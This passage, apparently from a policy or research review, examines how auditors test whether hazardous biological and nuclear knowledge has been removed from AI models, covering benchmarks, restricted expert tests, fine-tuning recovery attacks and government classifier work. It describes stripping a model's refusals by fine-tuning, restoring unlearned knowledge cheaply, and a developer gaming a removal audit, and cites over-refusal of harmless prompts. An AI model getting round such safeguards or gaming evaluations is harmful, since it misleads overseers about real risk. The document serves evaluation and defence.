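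A multiple-choice reply that is only a letter can't leak a protocol, but it may also have little to do with what the model knows. The shortcuts that O'Brien and colleagues examined can inflate a score, and Gu and colleagues found a distortion in the other direction. They tested nine unlearning methods and gave the models a fifth option, "I don't know". Several models with general abilities badly damaged by unlearning chose it often, which looked like honest ignorance. But those models kept choosing it when the researchers replaced its text with a sentence about the weather in California. When the researchers shuffled the options, the models' preference for the special option fell towards chance, because they had been choosing it by its position.

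One result in the same study favours multiple choice. A model trained to say that it doesn't know often did so in conversation, but its accuracy on the WMDP biology questions remained high. Counting refusals would have missed the knowledge that the crude four-option test detected. This matters for how people now use the benchmark. *ICCU*, whose subtitle describes its approach as in-context unlearning through refusal rules, presents WMDP as a measure of whether a model "can be prevented from disclosing" dangerous information. Li and colleagues intended a low score to mean that the model probably lacks the information, which is what an auditor of knowledge removal needs to know.

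Damage to the model as a whole can also produce a score near 25%. Of the methods that Li and colleagues compared with RMU, one cut Zephyr's conversation rating from 7.33 to 1.00. When Sadhu and colleagues pushed three gentler methods harder, accuracy on the forget set fell to between 23% and 25%, but the general exam score also fell close to guessing, to between 20% and 29.5%. These models failed the biology questions because they could no longer answer questions in general. For this reason, nearly every paper reports a general score beside the WMDP score, and any that doesn't is less trustworthy.

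Even a sound score applies only to the version of the model that was tested. Companies commonly compress a finished model by storing its internal numbers less precisely, which makes it cheaper to run. Sadhu and colleagues compressed unlearned models and asked them the WMDP biology questions again. Some of the knowledge came back in models treated with the methods that had worked best before compression. They report a gain of up to 5 percentage points in their abstract and 6 to 7 in their introduction. They attribute this to unlearning spreading its adjustments over billions of numbers. Each number moves by about a millionth, while the gaps between the values that the compressed format can store are hundreds of times wider, so rounding erases most of the adjustments. The methods that held up under compression had mostly changed very little to begin with, lowering accuracy by 1.6 points on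 average. The researchers also propose a method that they say avoids both failures, and other groups can test that claim on the same questions.

On 122 questions, a gain of five or six points is smaller than the margin of error for random guessing, so an auditor with only the withheld set could have compared the two versions and seen no difference.

WMDP's hardest weakness to fix is that it tests one fact at a time. Building a weapon means choosing a route, carrying out many steps in order, and working out what went wrong when one fails. Li and colleagues concede that their questions may miss hazards that appear only in longer, end-to-end tests. They also point out that a model with a high score may be harmless because it can't combine the facts. The opposite error is more serious for an audit. A model might miss most of the questions but still help someone who already has the facts and needs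 advice on combining them. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could help when a user supplied the facts.

Averaging makes this worse because WMDP gives every question the same weight. Suppose a process has ten steps, nine of which are in any textbook. On a test with one question per step, a model that has forgotten those nine but remembers the tenth would look like a success, and a model that has forgotten only the tenth would look like a failure. Yet the first model would be more useful to an attacker, who could look up the other nine steps. An auditor could give the hard steps more weight, but publishing the weights would reveal which steps are hard.

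### Why researchers keep using a public test

WMDP has too many faults to serve as a developer's only proof that a model is safe. Li and colleagues themselves warn that using it alone "may yield a false sense of model safety". They suggest using a score above some threshold to flag a model for closer examination by experts. The test suits that role because a high score is stronger evidence that removal failed than a low score is that it worked. If a developer says that it has removed dangerous biology and the model still gets 60% on WMDP, the removal has very probably failed, and no secret questions are needed to show it. A score of 26% would not settle whether the removal had worked.

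The stronger defence is that anyone can repeat the test. The UK government hosts an open collection of AI tests, and a researcher can install its version of the questions, Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, as an ordinary software package and run it on any model they can query. They can also check the prompt and scoring and look for bad questions. Most of the criticism in this section was possible because of that access. It let Gu and colleagues rearrange the answer options, and it let Sadhu and colleagues compare several methods, including other people's, on the same scale. If a company had reported RMU's success on a private test, outsiders would have had to trust its account of what the scores meant.

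Open access also encourages the tuning described above and lets the questions leak into training data, which could make a model look more dangerous than it is. As a partial remedy, an auditor could publish most of a question set, keep back a random share, and compare the two scores after each removal. If the public score fell much further than the private one, the removal had probably been fitted to the published questions. Because the private share would be random rather than the most sensitive part, a leak would do no more harm than publication. The auditor would need to hold back more than 122 questions, though. For an 80% chance of catching a model that retains a tenth of the answers, the private share would need about 275.

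## Tests with restricted questions and vetted experts

Some organisations outside government keep nearly the whole test private, not just a share of the questions. This lets them ask about practical laboratory work, where WMDP mostly covers theory, without publishing a study guide. But most of these tests measure what a model can do or which requests it refuses. The three main ones weren't designed to check whether a developer had removed knowledge from a model, so an auditor would have to change them first.

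### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio, a Boston biosecurity non-profit, published the Virology Capabilities Test with the Center for AI Safety in April 2025. The test has 322 questions about practical work with viruses, many with images, and focuses on troubleshooting experiments. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), 57 virologists helped to develop the questions, often from obscure problems in their own experiments, and tried to make them hard to answer with a web search. The test covers methods with both peaceful and harmful uses, but SecureBio left out overtly hazardous material, so these are still proxy questions.

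To get a baseline, the researchers gave virologists questions from their own specialities that the virologists hadn't helped to write or review. Even with internet access, they averaged 22.1%, according to the post *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts on questions in their own fields. Among older models, GPT-4o did better than 53% of the experts and Gemini 1.5 Pro better than 67%. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken the test.

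The experts' score looks low partly because an answer counts as right only if it includes all the correct options. If a question lists five statements and a virologist has a 74% chance of judging each one correctly, the chance of getting all five right is 0.74⁵, or 22%. A model that judged 85% of the statements correctly would score 44%. This marking makes lucky guesses rare, since flipping a coin for each statement would score about 3%, compared with 25% for guessing on WMDP. But it can also hide partial knowledge. A model that still judged 60% of the statements correctly would score only 8%, which could be mistaken for ignorance. Auditors should therefore also ask for the score on individual statements.

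SecureBio gives the GPT-5.5 score a margin of 0.3 points. A margin that narrow can only reflect variation across repeated runs on the same questions. The choice of questions adds a standard error of √(0.52 × 0.48 / 322), or 2.8 points, so the score is a less precise estimate of practical virology knowledge in general.

Outsiders can see the scores but not the full set of questions. SecureBio publishes results for models from nine companies on a public dashboard. Companies also report results on the test in their own documents, but these are harder to compare. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked several of these documents against STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, and found that developers report variants of the virology test differently. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of the 19 applicable criteria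 for any one test. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists 279 questions in the full virology test, while SecureBio counts 322. SecureBio may have withheld or dropped the other 43, and a reader would need to know which to compare two scores.

### BioTIER measures refusals

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes a SecureBio test of what models refuse to answer. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote its 542 prompts by hand, and each prompt needed consensus approval over three rounds of review. The researchers recommend that models refuse the 249 prompts on the most dangerous topics for both ordinary users and verified scientists; answer the 149 on research with both beneficial and harmful uses only for verified scientists; and always answer the 144 on harmless biology.

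They ran every prompt ten times on each of 52 models from 10 developers. Unless a company's filter blocked the request, three small AI models judged by majority vote whether the reply contained the substance of what the prompt asked for. On the 398 prompts that a model should refuse for ordinary users, refusal rates ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also answered only 76.3% of the harmless prompts, while most models answered more than 98%. Most models answered every question on one dangerous topic, which the paper identifies only by a code name so that readers don't learn what to ask.

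These refusal rates are very weak evidence of what the models know. Marshall and colleagues retested four of the models in July 2026, weeks after the first runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, and GPT-5.5's had fallen from 67.2% to 52.3%. Nearly all of Gemini's refusals in the retest came from a filter around the model, while none had in the first runs. The scoring is also unsuited to testing removal because a wrong answer counts the same as a right one. A model that had lost the knowledge but made up answers would score as badly as one that had kept it.

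### The Biothreat Benchmark Generation pilot

The Biothreat Benchmark Generation project has experts judge the content of the answers. It produced three papers in 2025. The first maps the tasks involved in a bacterial attack, the second explains how the team wrote questions about those tasks, and the third reports a pilot. The team kept only questions that were hard to answer with ordinary search tools.

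In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) put 1,010 open-ended prompts to one open-source model. The model refused about 8% of them, even though the researchers used methods for getting past refusals. Fifteen experts in microbiology, biodefence, or how terrorists and states operate in secret then rated 942 answers. Each expert read between 200 and 400, so each answer received roughly three to six ratings. The average scores out of ten were 7.3 for accuracy, 4.8 for completeness and 3.4 for danger. The experts also rated novelty and how readily a user would accept the answer. About 10% of the answers crossed the lower of two thresholds on accuracy, completeness and danger together, and 1% crossed the higher one. The researchers graded the model B+ or A− overall, depending on the threshold.

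The prompts come without reference answers, which would make a stolen copy less useful, but every result then depends on the graders' judgement. Ackerman and colleagues also withhold the model's name, because publicising a model that refuses so little could be an information hazard. This is reasonable, but it means nobody else can repeat the pilot.

Readers can still check the published tables, and one of them appears to be wrong. The paper reports that 47.6% of answers crossed the lower threshold either on danger or on accuracy and completeness together, but in the breakdown by category the same measure ranges from 75.9% to 94.4%. An overall figure can't be lower than the figure for every category it combines. The 47.6% fits the paper's other results, so the mistake is probably in the breakdown, which shows every category failing on this measure. *BioVeil MATRIX* (2026) criticizes the project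 more broadly for concentrating on separate tasks and having no explicit scale for how misuse escalates.

### What a test of removal would need

To test removal, an auditor needs a version of the model that doesn't refuse. For the GPT-5.5 test, OpenAI switched off the biology filter around the model, and SecureBio saw no refusals on the virology questions. Claude Opus 4 refused to answer more than 90% of the questions in a companion test on dangerous human pathogens. SecureBio can score such a model on the questions it did answer, but those are probably the less sensitive ones.

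Switching off the filter may not stop a model from refusing. GPT-5.5 still refused most runs on several protein design tasks, apparently because of its own training. It sometimes said it was refusing and then gave a correct answer. For a later model, OpenAI supplied a "railfree" version alongside the version it planned to launch, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. An auditor of knowledge removal would want the railfree version.

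The auditor also needs to test a comparison model that never learned the material. If a model scores 20% after removal, it may have kept some of the knowledge, or general scientific sense may be enough to score 20% on that test. The expert baseline can't distinguish these possibilities, because the experts have the knowledge. In the pottery example, the comparison model would be trained in the same way but without the pottery's notes. Suppose the original model scores 50%, the treated model 20% and the comparison model 12%. The removal has then eliminated (50 − 20) / (50 − 12), or about 79%, of the advantage that the knowledge gave.

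To get such a comparison for its largest model, a company would have to pay to train the model twice. Training a pair of smaller models would cost less, but the auditor would have to assume that the result also holds for the large model.

The test should also include questions that the treated model ought to answer as well as before. SecureBio already has a suitable pair of private tests, both modelled on the virology test. One covers methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs, and GPT-5.5 scored 56.2% on it. The other covers work on pathogens that experts consider especially open to misuse, and GPT-5.5 scored 64.7%. A precise removal should lower the pathogen score and barely change the molecular biology score. The auditor should also disconnect web search, which SecureBio provides in some of its other tests, because a model could use it to look up the removed knowledge.

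BioTIER would need a way to mark answers right or wrong, which Marshall and colleagues plan to develop. They recommend keeping the most dangerous material out of training data, and would allow specially vetted researchers to use the prompts about that material to check what a model still knows afterwards.

### Keeping custody of the questions

Keeping test questions restricted starts with the people who write them. In an undated guide for contributors to a test of practical laboratory skills, SecureBio requires at least a year of graduate-level laboratory research and a signed agreement that covers privacy and pay. It doesn't let contributors draft questions with AI tools, since typing a question into a chatbot may expose it to a developer. It also hides each writer's identity from the reviewers. These rules establish competence and a legal duty, but they are much weaker than the background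 investigation for a security clearance.

The owner then decides whether to hand the test over. Developers and verified biosecurity researchers can request BioTIER, according to SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, and Reflection AI ran it on its own model. According to its *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment*, SecureBio runs its more closely held tests on the developer's behalf and doesn't share the solutions or scoring information. It reports only summary figures, so that the developer can't see which tasks the model failed and work on those. This protects the answers, but the questions still reach the developer's servers as prompts.

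Google DeepMind (2026) says that contracts and "zero-logging protocols", under which a company doesn't record the prompts, have long kept outside testers' questions confidential. SecureBio also forbids companies from training on any part of its tests. A tester can't easily check whether a company has kept either promise, although a secure enclave could enforce part of the arrangement in hardware.

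The ban on training needs careful wording in a removal audit. A developer that wanted to cheat would make its model unlearn the particular test questions, rather than teach it the answers as it would in a capability test. A contract that prohibits only training to raise a score might not cover that.

Owners also try to detect leaks. They can put a marker string, a long random sequence that appears nowhere else, in every test file. A developer can then search its training data for the string and discard any file that contains it. If a finished model can complete the string, it has probably learned from one of the test files. SecureBio adds such strings and looks for tasks that may have leaked to the public. A marker won't reveal a question copied without it, so SecureBio also keeps some tasks that it shares with nobody and regularly compares scores on these with scores on the shared tasks.

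Once a question leaks, its owner has to retire it. Earlier results that relied on it become doubtful, and a specialist has to write a replacement. The retired question may be as hazardous as before, so it still needs secure storage.

### Automated graders also read the answers

Three AI models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, grade the replies to BioTIER's prompts. Any reply that got past the tested company's filter went to all three. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone gave about 3,750 substantive replies to prompts that it should have refused (94.4% of responses to 398 prompts, each asked ten times). The graders are commercial models that run on their owners' servers or those of cloud partners, so the owner of the test needs the same promises about logging and training from every company that supplies a grader as from the tested developer.

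In a removal audit, the replies would come from a model without safeguards and could be more dangerous. The developer might also object to competitors' systems reading them.

A grader can see more than the tested model does. World Class Bio, another private SecureBio test, has 96 open-ended questions on knowledge that only a handful of experts have. Graders compare each answer with a list of points that it must and must not contain. An automated grader therefore needs access to this list, which is a short answer key to very hard questions.

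An auditor can run the grader on its own machine or write questions that need no AI grader. For the virology test, a simple program can compare the selected options with the answer key. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), written by 14 specialists, has a version in which the model accepts or refuses a task and chooses its reasons from a fixed list of terms, so a program can mark that too. But neither format lets the model explain a procedure, and the explanation may be the best evidence of whether it knows enough to help someone carry one out.

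Marshall and colleagues report that their three graders all agreed on about 96% of the replies. The graders only had to decide whether each reply contained the requested information. Deciding whether that information is correct is much harder, and an auditor still needs specialists to do it.

### How few people can judge the answers

AI Frontiers puts the number of virologists from top programmes at a few hundred, and individual projects use far fewer specialists. SecureBio used three of its own staff for its open-ended conversations with GPT-5.5. They had a combined 36 years of laboratory experience and spent a combined 22 hours or so on the work. Even they struggled to judge the full extent of the model's knowledge, because it often refused questions in two of their specialities.

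Grading long answers is also slow. If each rating in the pilot by Ackerman and colleagues took three minutes, 15 experts rating 300 answers each would have needed a total of 225 hours for one model. An audit that compared the original model, the treated model and one that never learned the material would take three times as long.

The best models are also harder to grade. When GPT-5.5 disagrees with the answer key on a virology question, the key could be wrong, and a specialist who scores lower than the model may not be able to tell. This is probably less of a problem for a treated model, which should know less than the specialist if the removal worked. But the auditor still has to grade the original model for comparison.

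SecureBio pays its contributors per question and offers $200 to anyone who recruits a specialist with at least five questions good enough for the final set. It acknowledges that some employers restrict paid outside work, which further reduces the supply of specialists. Part of the money comes from the companies whose models SecureBio tests. It asks some companies to cover the cost of testing but says it never accepts funding that depends on the results. Sentinel Bio, Coefficient Giving and several AI firms funded BioTIER, and Marshall and colleagues say that none of these funders had a role in the design, the analysis or the paper.

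Ackerman and colleagues don't report how often the experts agreed, and they discarded any score more than a quarter of the scale away from the median for that answer. If three experts rated an answer's danger at 2, 5 and 9, this rule would leave only the 5, although one expert thought the answer almost certainly safe and another thought it would probably do harm. They defend the rule by reporting that it moved the medians by less than 2%. But dropping scores far from a median seldom moves it much, so this doesn't show that the experts agreed.

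In a removal audit, a model that has lost a procedure and one that can still outline it might differ by only two or three points on such a scale. If graders often differ by that much, the auditor needs many ratings per answer to tell the two models apart. Publishing the spread of the scores would let outsiders judge whether the graders agreed closely enough, without revealing a question. The auditor should also hide from the graders which model wrote each answer, because a grader who expects the knowledge to be gone may mistake a vague answer for evidence that it is.

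## Tests that try to bring the knowledge back

Even a good specialist often can't tell from a vague answer whether a model has lost a procedure or is only failing to produce it. A recovery test, in which the auditor trains a copy of the model further or reads its internal signals directly, gives better evidence. O'Brien and colleagues cite several papers arguing that if a model withstands many different recovery attempts, it probably lacks the knowledge altogether.

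The auditor needs texts to train the copy on, and the most informative ones are hazardous. A successful test also produces a model with the hazardous knowledge restored, and that model may no longer refuse requests.

### Telling restored knowledge from new knowledge

A copy that answers correctly after further training may have learned the answer from the new texts. If the auditor in the pottery example trains a copy on the page that gives 780 °C for forty minutes, and the copy repeats those figures, the auditor can't tell from this whether the removal worked. The auditor could instead train a copy on the rest of the notes and then ask about cooling. A correct answer would then probably come from knowledge the model had kept. The auditor could also give the same texts to a comparison model that had never been trained on the notes. If the treated model learns much faster, it had probably kept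 some of the knowledge.

The safest version of this test uses no hazardous texts. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filtered models with models treated by circuit breaking, which leaves the training data unchanged and trains a finished model to scramble its internal signals on dangerous subjects. They then trained both kinds on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology. The circuit-breaking models quickly regained their scores on biological weapons questions, while the filtered models did not improve. The Wikipedia text could hardly have taught the answers, so circuit breaking must have left the knowledge in place. An auditor should run this test first, though it can still produce a model with restored knowledge.

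The researchers then trained the models on the biology papers they had used to build the filter, going through the collection twice and making about 10,000 small adjustments to each model. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models treated with earlier methods. On a version of WMDP in which the model rates each answer separately, the strictest filter had lowered accuracy from 36.3% to 24.4%, about the level of guessing, before this training began. But no model withstood further training when the prompt also included a passage containing the answer.

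O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. Maiwald and colleagues interpret the same experiment less favourably, as a measure of what it costs to restore the knowledge. They estimate that one full run would cost about $50 in computing time for someone who already has suitable texts.

Recovery tests can also wrongly suggest that the knowledge has returned. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% on the WMDP biology questions, so a model can improve its score by learning test-taking tricks. When they trained filtered models on deliberately false biology documents, scores often rose. They suspect the documents helped the models exploit patterns in the questions. An auditor should therefore retest with questions that have no answer options before reporting that the knowledge has returned.

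### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI ran a more aggressive test before it released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and alter. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, imagined an attacker who couldn't build such a model from scratch but could spend millions of dollars altering it. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused, and trained it on biology tasks using a web browser.

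The model had scored zero on one set of detailed questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, but its score rose above the experts' 20%. It was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It scored below OpenAI's o3, which wasn't available for download, on all but one of the company's own biology tests. In SecureBio's tests it did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, an openly available model, with web browsing.

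These results helped OpenAI decide to release gpt-oss, but they are weak evidence about removal. The company had filtered hazardous material out of the training data, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that restoring it might have made the model more capable. They attribute most of the improvement in biology to the model no longer refusing and to its use of a browser. They also found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as another OpenAI model, o4-mini, even though gpt-oss had seen only about half as much biology data. Filtering may therefore have removed little that these tests measure, leaving little to bring back.

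The training material included WMDP's biology and chemistry questions, so those questions could no longer test the altered model. An auditor who needs questions for both training and testing has to split them before training.

### Fast recovery in biological sequence models

In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) used a set of tests called BioRiskEval on Evo 2, an openly released model that learns from DNA sequences. Its developers had excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells from its training data. In one test, the researchers trained Evo 2 on some of the excluded viruses but held back one species. After 50 steps, or 43 minutes on a single high-end chip, the model predicted the held-back species' sequences about as well as harmless DNA from its original training.

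This worked because the species was closely related to those in the new training data. When the researchers held back a whole genus, the next larger biological grouping, 1,000 training steps reduced the model's average error measure by only about 20% in one virus family. In another family, 2,000 steps made no significant difference.

Wei and colleagues also tested whether the model could predict how mutations affect viruses. Training for 2,000 steps raised the correlation between its predictions and laboratory measurements from 0.034 to 0.164, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. The higher figure was close to the result for a protein model trained without a filter. They call the correlation modest and say that the model is not readily exploitable for harm.

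They got almost the same result, 0.159, without retraining Evo 2, by using 5,600 laboratory measurements to fit a simple formula that turned the model's internal signals into predictions. They infer that Evo 2 had acquired the relevant knowledge despite the filter. But they also report that Evo 2 beat an ordinary language model by 52.8% on this test, so a model with no training on DNA sequences scored about 0.10. The measurements used to fit the formula could therefore account for much of the result.

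Wei and colleagues had no unfiltered version of Evo 2 to compare with. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models in pairs, one filtered and one unfiltered. When they trained a filtered model further on laboratory data about non-viral proteins only, it made up 63% of its original deficit in predicting viral mutations. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, so the gap between the two narrowed by only about a fifth. Without the unfiltered model, an auditor might have reported that most of the ability had returned.

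### What the researchers shared and withheld

| Study | Training material | Where the retraining ran | Released | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biology papers, available to registered users | Isambard, a British research cluster | Filtered and unfiltered models, code | Documents removed by the filter |
| Wallace and colleagues | Public and private question sets, online protocols with added errors | OpenAI's own training system | Scores and a general description | The altered model, detailed methods |
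| Wei and colleagues | Public virus sequences and laboratory measurements | Rented Amazon machines | Results, link to a code repository | Nothing stated |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Public protein sequences | Isambard-AI, a publicly funded British cluster | Methods and results | All models, filtered data, retraining code |

Most of this material was already public, but the groups disagreed about how much caution it required. Wei and colleagues argue that their study doesn't expand the threat because all the data and code they used were already available. Maiwald and colleagues also used public sequences, but they describe their main conclusion as a possible information hazard and withheld every model. SecureBio staff took part in both studies. Withholding is easier to defend for models than for results, because a finished model spares an attacker the work of selecting data and training. However,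 withholding models makes the findings harder for outsiders to check.

O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents their filter had removed but printed a random sample of 100 of its 6,178 blocked terms. The sample helps readers judge the filter but creates a small attention hazard. Because the researchers also released the unfiltered model, a thief who stole one of their retrained copies would gain little.

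Securing the altered gpt-oss mattered more, because it hardly ever refused and OpenAI had trained it to be as capable as possible in biology. Wallace and colleagues say that they didn't release it, but not whether OpenAI deleted it or who could still use it. Wei and colleagues don't say what happened to their retrained models either. The altered gpt-oss was only slightly better than models that anyone could already download, so its theft might have added little danger at the time. A restored copy of a company's most advanced private model could be much more capable than any public model, so an auditor would need to protect it more carefully.

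### Harmless texts make a weaker test

OpenAI trained gpt-oss partly on tasks related to creating biological threats. O'Brien and colleagues used only harmless proxy texts, which made their test safer to run but limited what it could show about real weapons knowledge. If such texts bring the knowledge back, the auditor has shown that the removal failed and doesn't need more dangerous material. If they don't, more hazardous texts might still succeed. The researchers say it is not well understood how the effort needed to build a truly hazardous collection relates to how well it would work.

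They also expect that attackers may find good texts harder to obtain than computing power, and that a collection could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expert help. If they are right, an auditor who assembles the ideal collection has created what an attacker lacks. With those texts and an openly released model, the attacker might need only the $50 training run that Maiwald and colleagues describe.

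A developer that filters its training data may already have a collection of hazardous documents, because the filter picks them out. Using those documents for the recovery test would avoid creating a second collection and would match the test to what the developer removed. But the test would miss any dangerous material that the filter hadn't recognised, and the auditor would depend on the developer's selection.

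The comparison between species and genus in BioRiskEval suggests a compromise. An auditor could start with texts distantly related to the removed knowledge and move closer in stages, stopping as soon as the knowledge returns. If it never returns, the auditor can report how close the texts came and leave the final stage to people authorised to handle more dangerous material. The result would still be partly guesswork, because the last few facts may behave differently from related ones.

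### Rules for keeping and destroying the material

Most of the custody measures documented in these studies are decisions about what to publish. O'Brien and colleagues also used papers that people must register to download. Registration gives the owner a list of recipients but little control over later copies. Stricter arrangements exist for medical records. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, cite services such as OpenSAFELY in England, where approved researchers send in code to run on the data and only checked results are released.

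Bloomfield and colleagues propose environments for hazardous pathogen data that are similar to the existing medical services. The computers would accept no incoming internet connections, and tamper-resistant logs would record who used or changed the data. Nobody could remove the weights of a model trained on highly hazardous material from the environment. These rules would suit a recovery test well, but Bloomfield and colleagues note that the medical services haven't handled large AI training runs, which may need special computing clusters. Their plan has five levels of control and covers newly created pathogen data, so someone would have to extend it to collections of published papers. In September 2026, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) still described the plan as a proposal.

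A recovery test also needs recorded destruction of the model copies, which the plan does not include. Before training starts, the auditor should decide how many copies may exist and where, because the number can grow quickly. Maiwald and colleagues tested their protein models every 500 steps during 5,000 steps of retraining, which could leave ten saved versions of each model. O'Brien and colleagues used four training runs per attack and tested 11 models. If every model went through every run, each attack produced 44 altered models. Half of the runs trained only a small add-on to the model. An auditor has to track these files too, because attaching one to the original model can restore the knowledge.

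At the end, one person could delete every listed copy, including backups, while a second person checks and signs the record. The record would cover only the copies the team knew about, so isolating the computers and limiting copies from the start provide more protection than careful deletion afterwards.

Deleting the restored model achieves little if the same person keeps both the training texts and the original model, since they could make it again. But if the auditor destroys the texts as well, nobody can repeat a disputed test. For a private model, the developer could keep the original and an independent custodian could keep the texts, so that neither could recreate the restored version alone. This doesn't work for an openly released model because anyone can get the original, so the texts need the strictest protection.

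## Classified tests by governments

Governments already have the guarded buildings, vetted staff and criminal penalties that the most dangerous recovery tests would need, and they are allowed to ask questions that nobody else may ask. They have nearly a monopoly on testing for knowledge of nuclear weapons design, because only cleared experts can lawfully know which answers are right. But outsiders seldom learn what the testers found, so it helps to treat each government test as a case report and separate what the testers did, what they disclosed, and what outsiders cannot check.

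### NNSA's tests of Claude

In April 2024 NNSA began testing Claude 3 Sonnet. That November Axios reported that the pilot programme would run until February 2025 and cover a newer model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic worked with Amazon's cloud business to prepare Claude for government use, and believed no other leading model had run in a top secret environment before. Anthropic appears to have released both models before NNSA tested them, so a bad result could have prompted fixes but could not have delayed either launch.

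In a top secret environment, the questions and answers stay inside the government's security system. This prevents most of the leaks that the pottery's auditor faced in storage, transmission and logging. A tester could still disclose the material, or the final report could reveal too much.

The testers used red teaming, in which experts try to make a system do what it shouldn't, and which works better for finding knowledge than for ruling it out. If a weapons designer gets Claude to explain a secret step correctly even once, Claude either had the knowledge or could work it out. If the designer fails, Claude may lack the knowledge, it may have refused, or the designer may have asked the wrong questions. Neither Axios nor Anthropic says whether NNSA had a version of Claude without refusals, how many questions the testers asked, or whether they drew on Restricted Data. Anthropic didn't disclose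 the findings, but it told Axios it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests.

Anthropic itself may not know the details. In the system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety document published with the model in May 2025, Anthropic said that it ran no nuclear-risk tests of its own and that NNSA gave it only high-level metrics and guidance. This protects the secrets but makes knowledge removal harder. If NNSA can tell a developer only that its model has too much weapons knowledge, the developer has to guess which documents to filter out of the training data.

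OpenAI wrote its own nuclear questions and published the results. In system cards from early 2025, it said that it had used no classified information or Restricted Data, which limited what it could assess about some steps in making a weapon. The US National Nuclear Security Administration could cover those steps, but its results stayed secret.

NNSA's results might show whether Heidy Khlaaf's objection, that a model which never had nuclear secrets has none to protect, applies to Claude. In the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan*, she calls the company's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon "security theater". If cleared testers found no secrets in Claude, she was right, at least about the models they tested. NNSA's later work with Anthropic doesn't show whether they found any, because an agency might help build a safeguard after a worrying result or as a precaution.

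### How the nuclear classifier kept both sides' secrets

After about a year of red teaming, NNSA and Anthropic began work on the classifier for nuclear topics. NNSA wrote a list of risk indicators, which are signs that distinguish conversations about developing weapons from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic says NNSA prepared the list at a classification level that let the company's staff see it, and the list was reportedly controlled but not classified. Anthropic's staff then turned it into a program that labels conversations, much as a spam filter labels email.

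NNSA and Anthropic then checked the labels with artificial prompts instead of users' conversations. NNSA supplied some examples and Anthropic generated the rest, because if NNSA had written a large set of realistic questions, its choice of questions might have revealed what it knew. There were more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. NNSA checked the scores, Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the cycle.

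Anthropic did not need to see the classified reasons behind a label, and NNSA did not need to read users' conversations. The labels still reveal a little, because someone who read a few hundred invented questions marked "worrying" or "harmless" could notice what the worrying ones had in common. NNSA presumably judged that its labels gave away no more than the indicator list already did.

In preliminary tests the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms, and 96.2% of all its labels were correct. The 3.8% of labels that were wrong were therefore all missed harmful prompts. Since the classifier missed 5.2% of the harmful prompts, about 73% of the test prompts (3.8% / 5.2%) were harmful. In a set of about 315 prompts, that would be some 230 harmful prompts and 85 harmless ones, with 12 harmful prompts missed. Misses are the more dangerous kind of error, and they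 are easy to misreport. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* first described the 5.2% as harmless conversations mislabelled as harmful, then corrected the error.

With so few prompts, the true rate of misses could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 9%, and a classifier with a false-alarm rate as high as 3.5% could still flag none of 85 harmless prompts. These ranges also assume that the prompts resemble what real users would type. Anthropic generated them from NNSA's examples and refined the classifier with NNSA's feedback on such prompts, so they were probably easier to classify than the conversations of someone trying to avoid detection.

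Anthropic also ran the classifier on part of Claude's real traffic. It wrongly flagged some conversations that mentioned nuclear weapons only in discussing current events in the Middle East. A second step, which reviews several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's red team, which didn't know it was running. These results suggest that the classifier works outside the laboratory, but they don't include a rate of misses. To measure that, someone would have to review conversations the classifier had passed.

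False alarms matter because harmful conversations are rare. If ten in a million conversations are about building a nuclear weapon and the classifier wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand, it would flag about a thousand harmless conversations per million, along with nine or ten of the harmful ones.

The scores don't measure how much the Claude model behind the classifier knows about nuclear secrets, and the method would be hard to adapt to an audit of removal. NNSA's experts only had to say whether a prompt was on a worrying topic, but in an audit they would have to say whether an answer was right, and a "yes" from a cleared expert confirms the secret. The indicator list might be more useful, since a developer could use it to look for worrying documents in its training data. Anthropic planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other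 companies could build similar classifiers with NNSA. Each new company with access to the indicators could leak them, and a list of signs of weapons work can create an attention hazard.

### What the 2024 memorandum asked agencies to test

President Biden made such testing a formal duty in October 2024, in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), usually called NSM-25. The memorandum divided the work by subject and secrecy. The US AI Safety Institute, a testing centre in the Commerce Department, was to lead voluntary, unclassified tests of new models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, among others. The memorandum assigned nuclear risk instead to the Energy Department, working mainly through NNSA.

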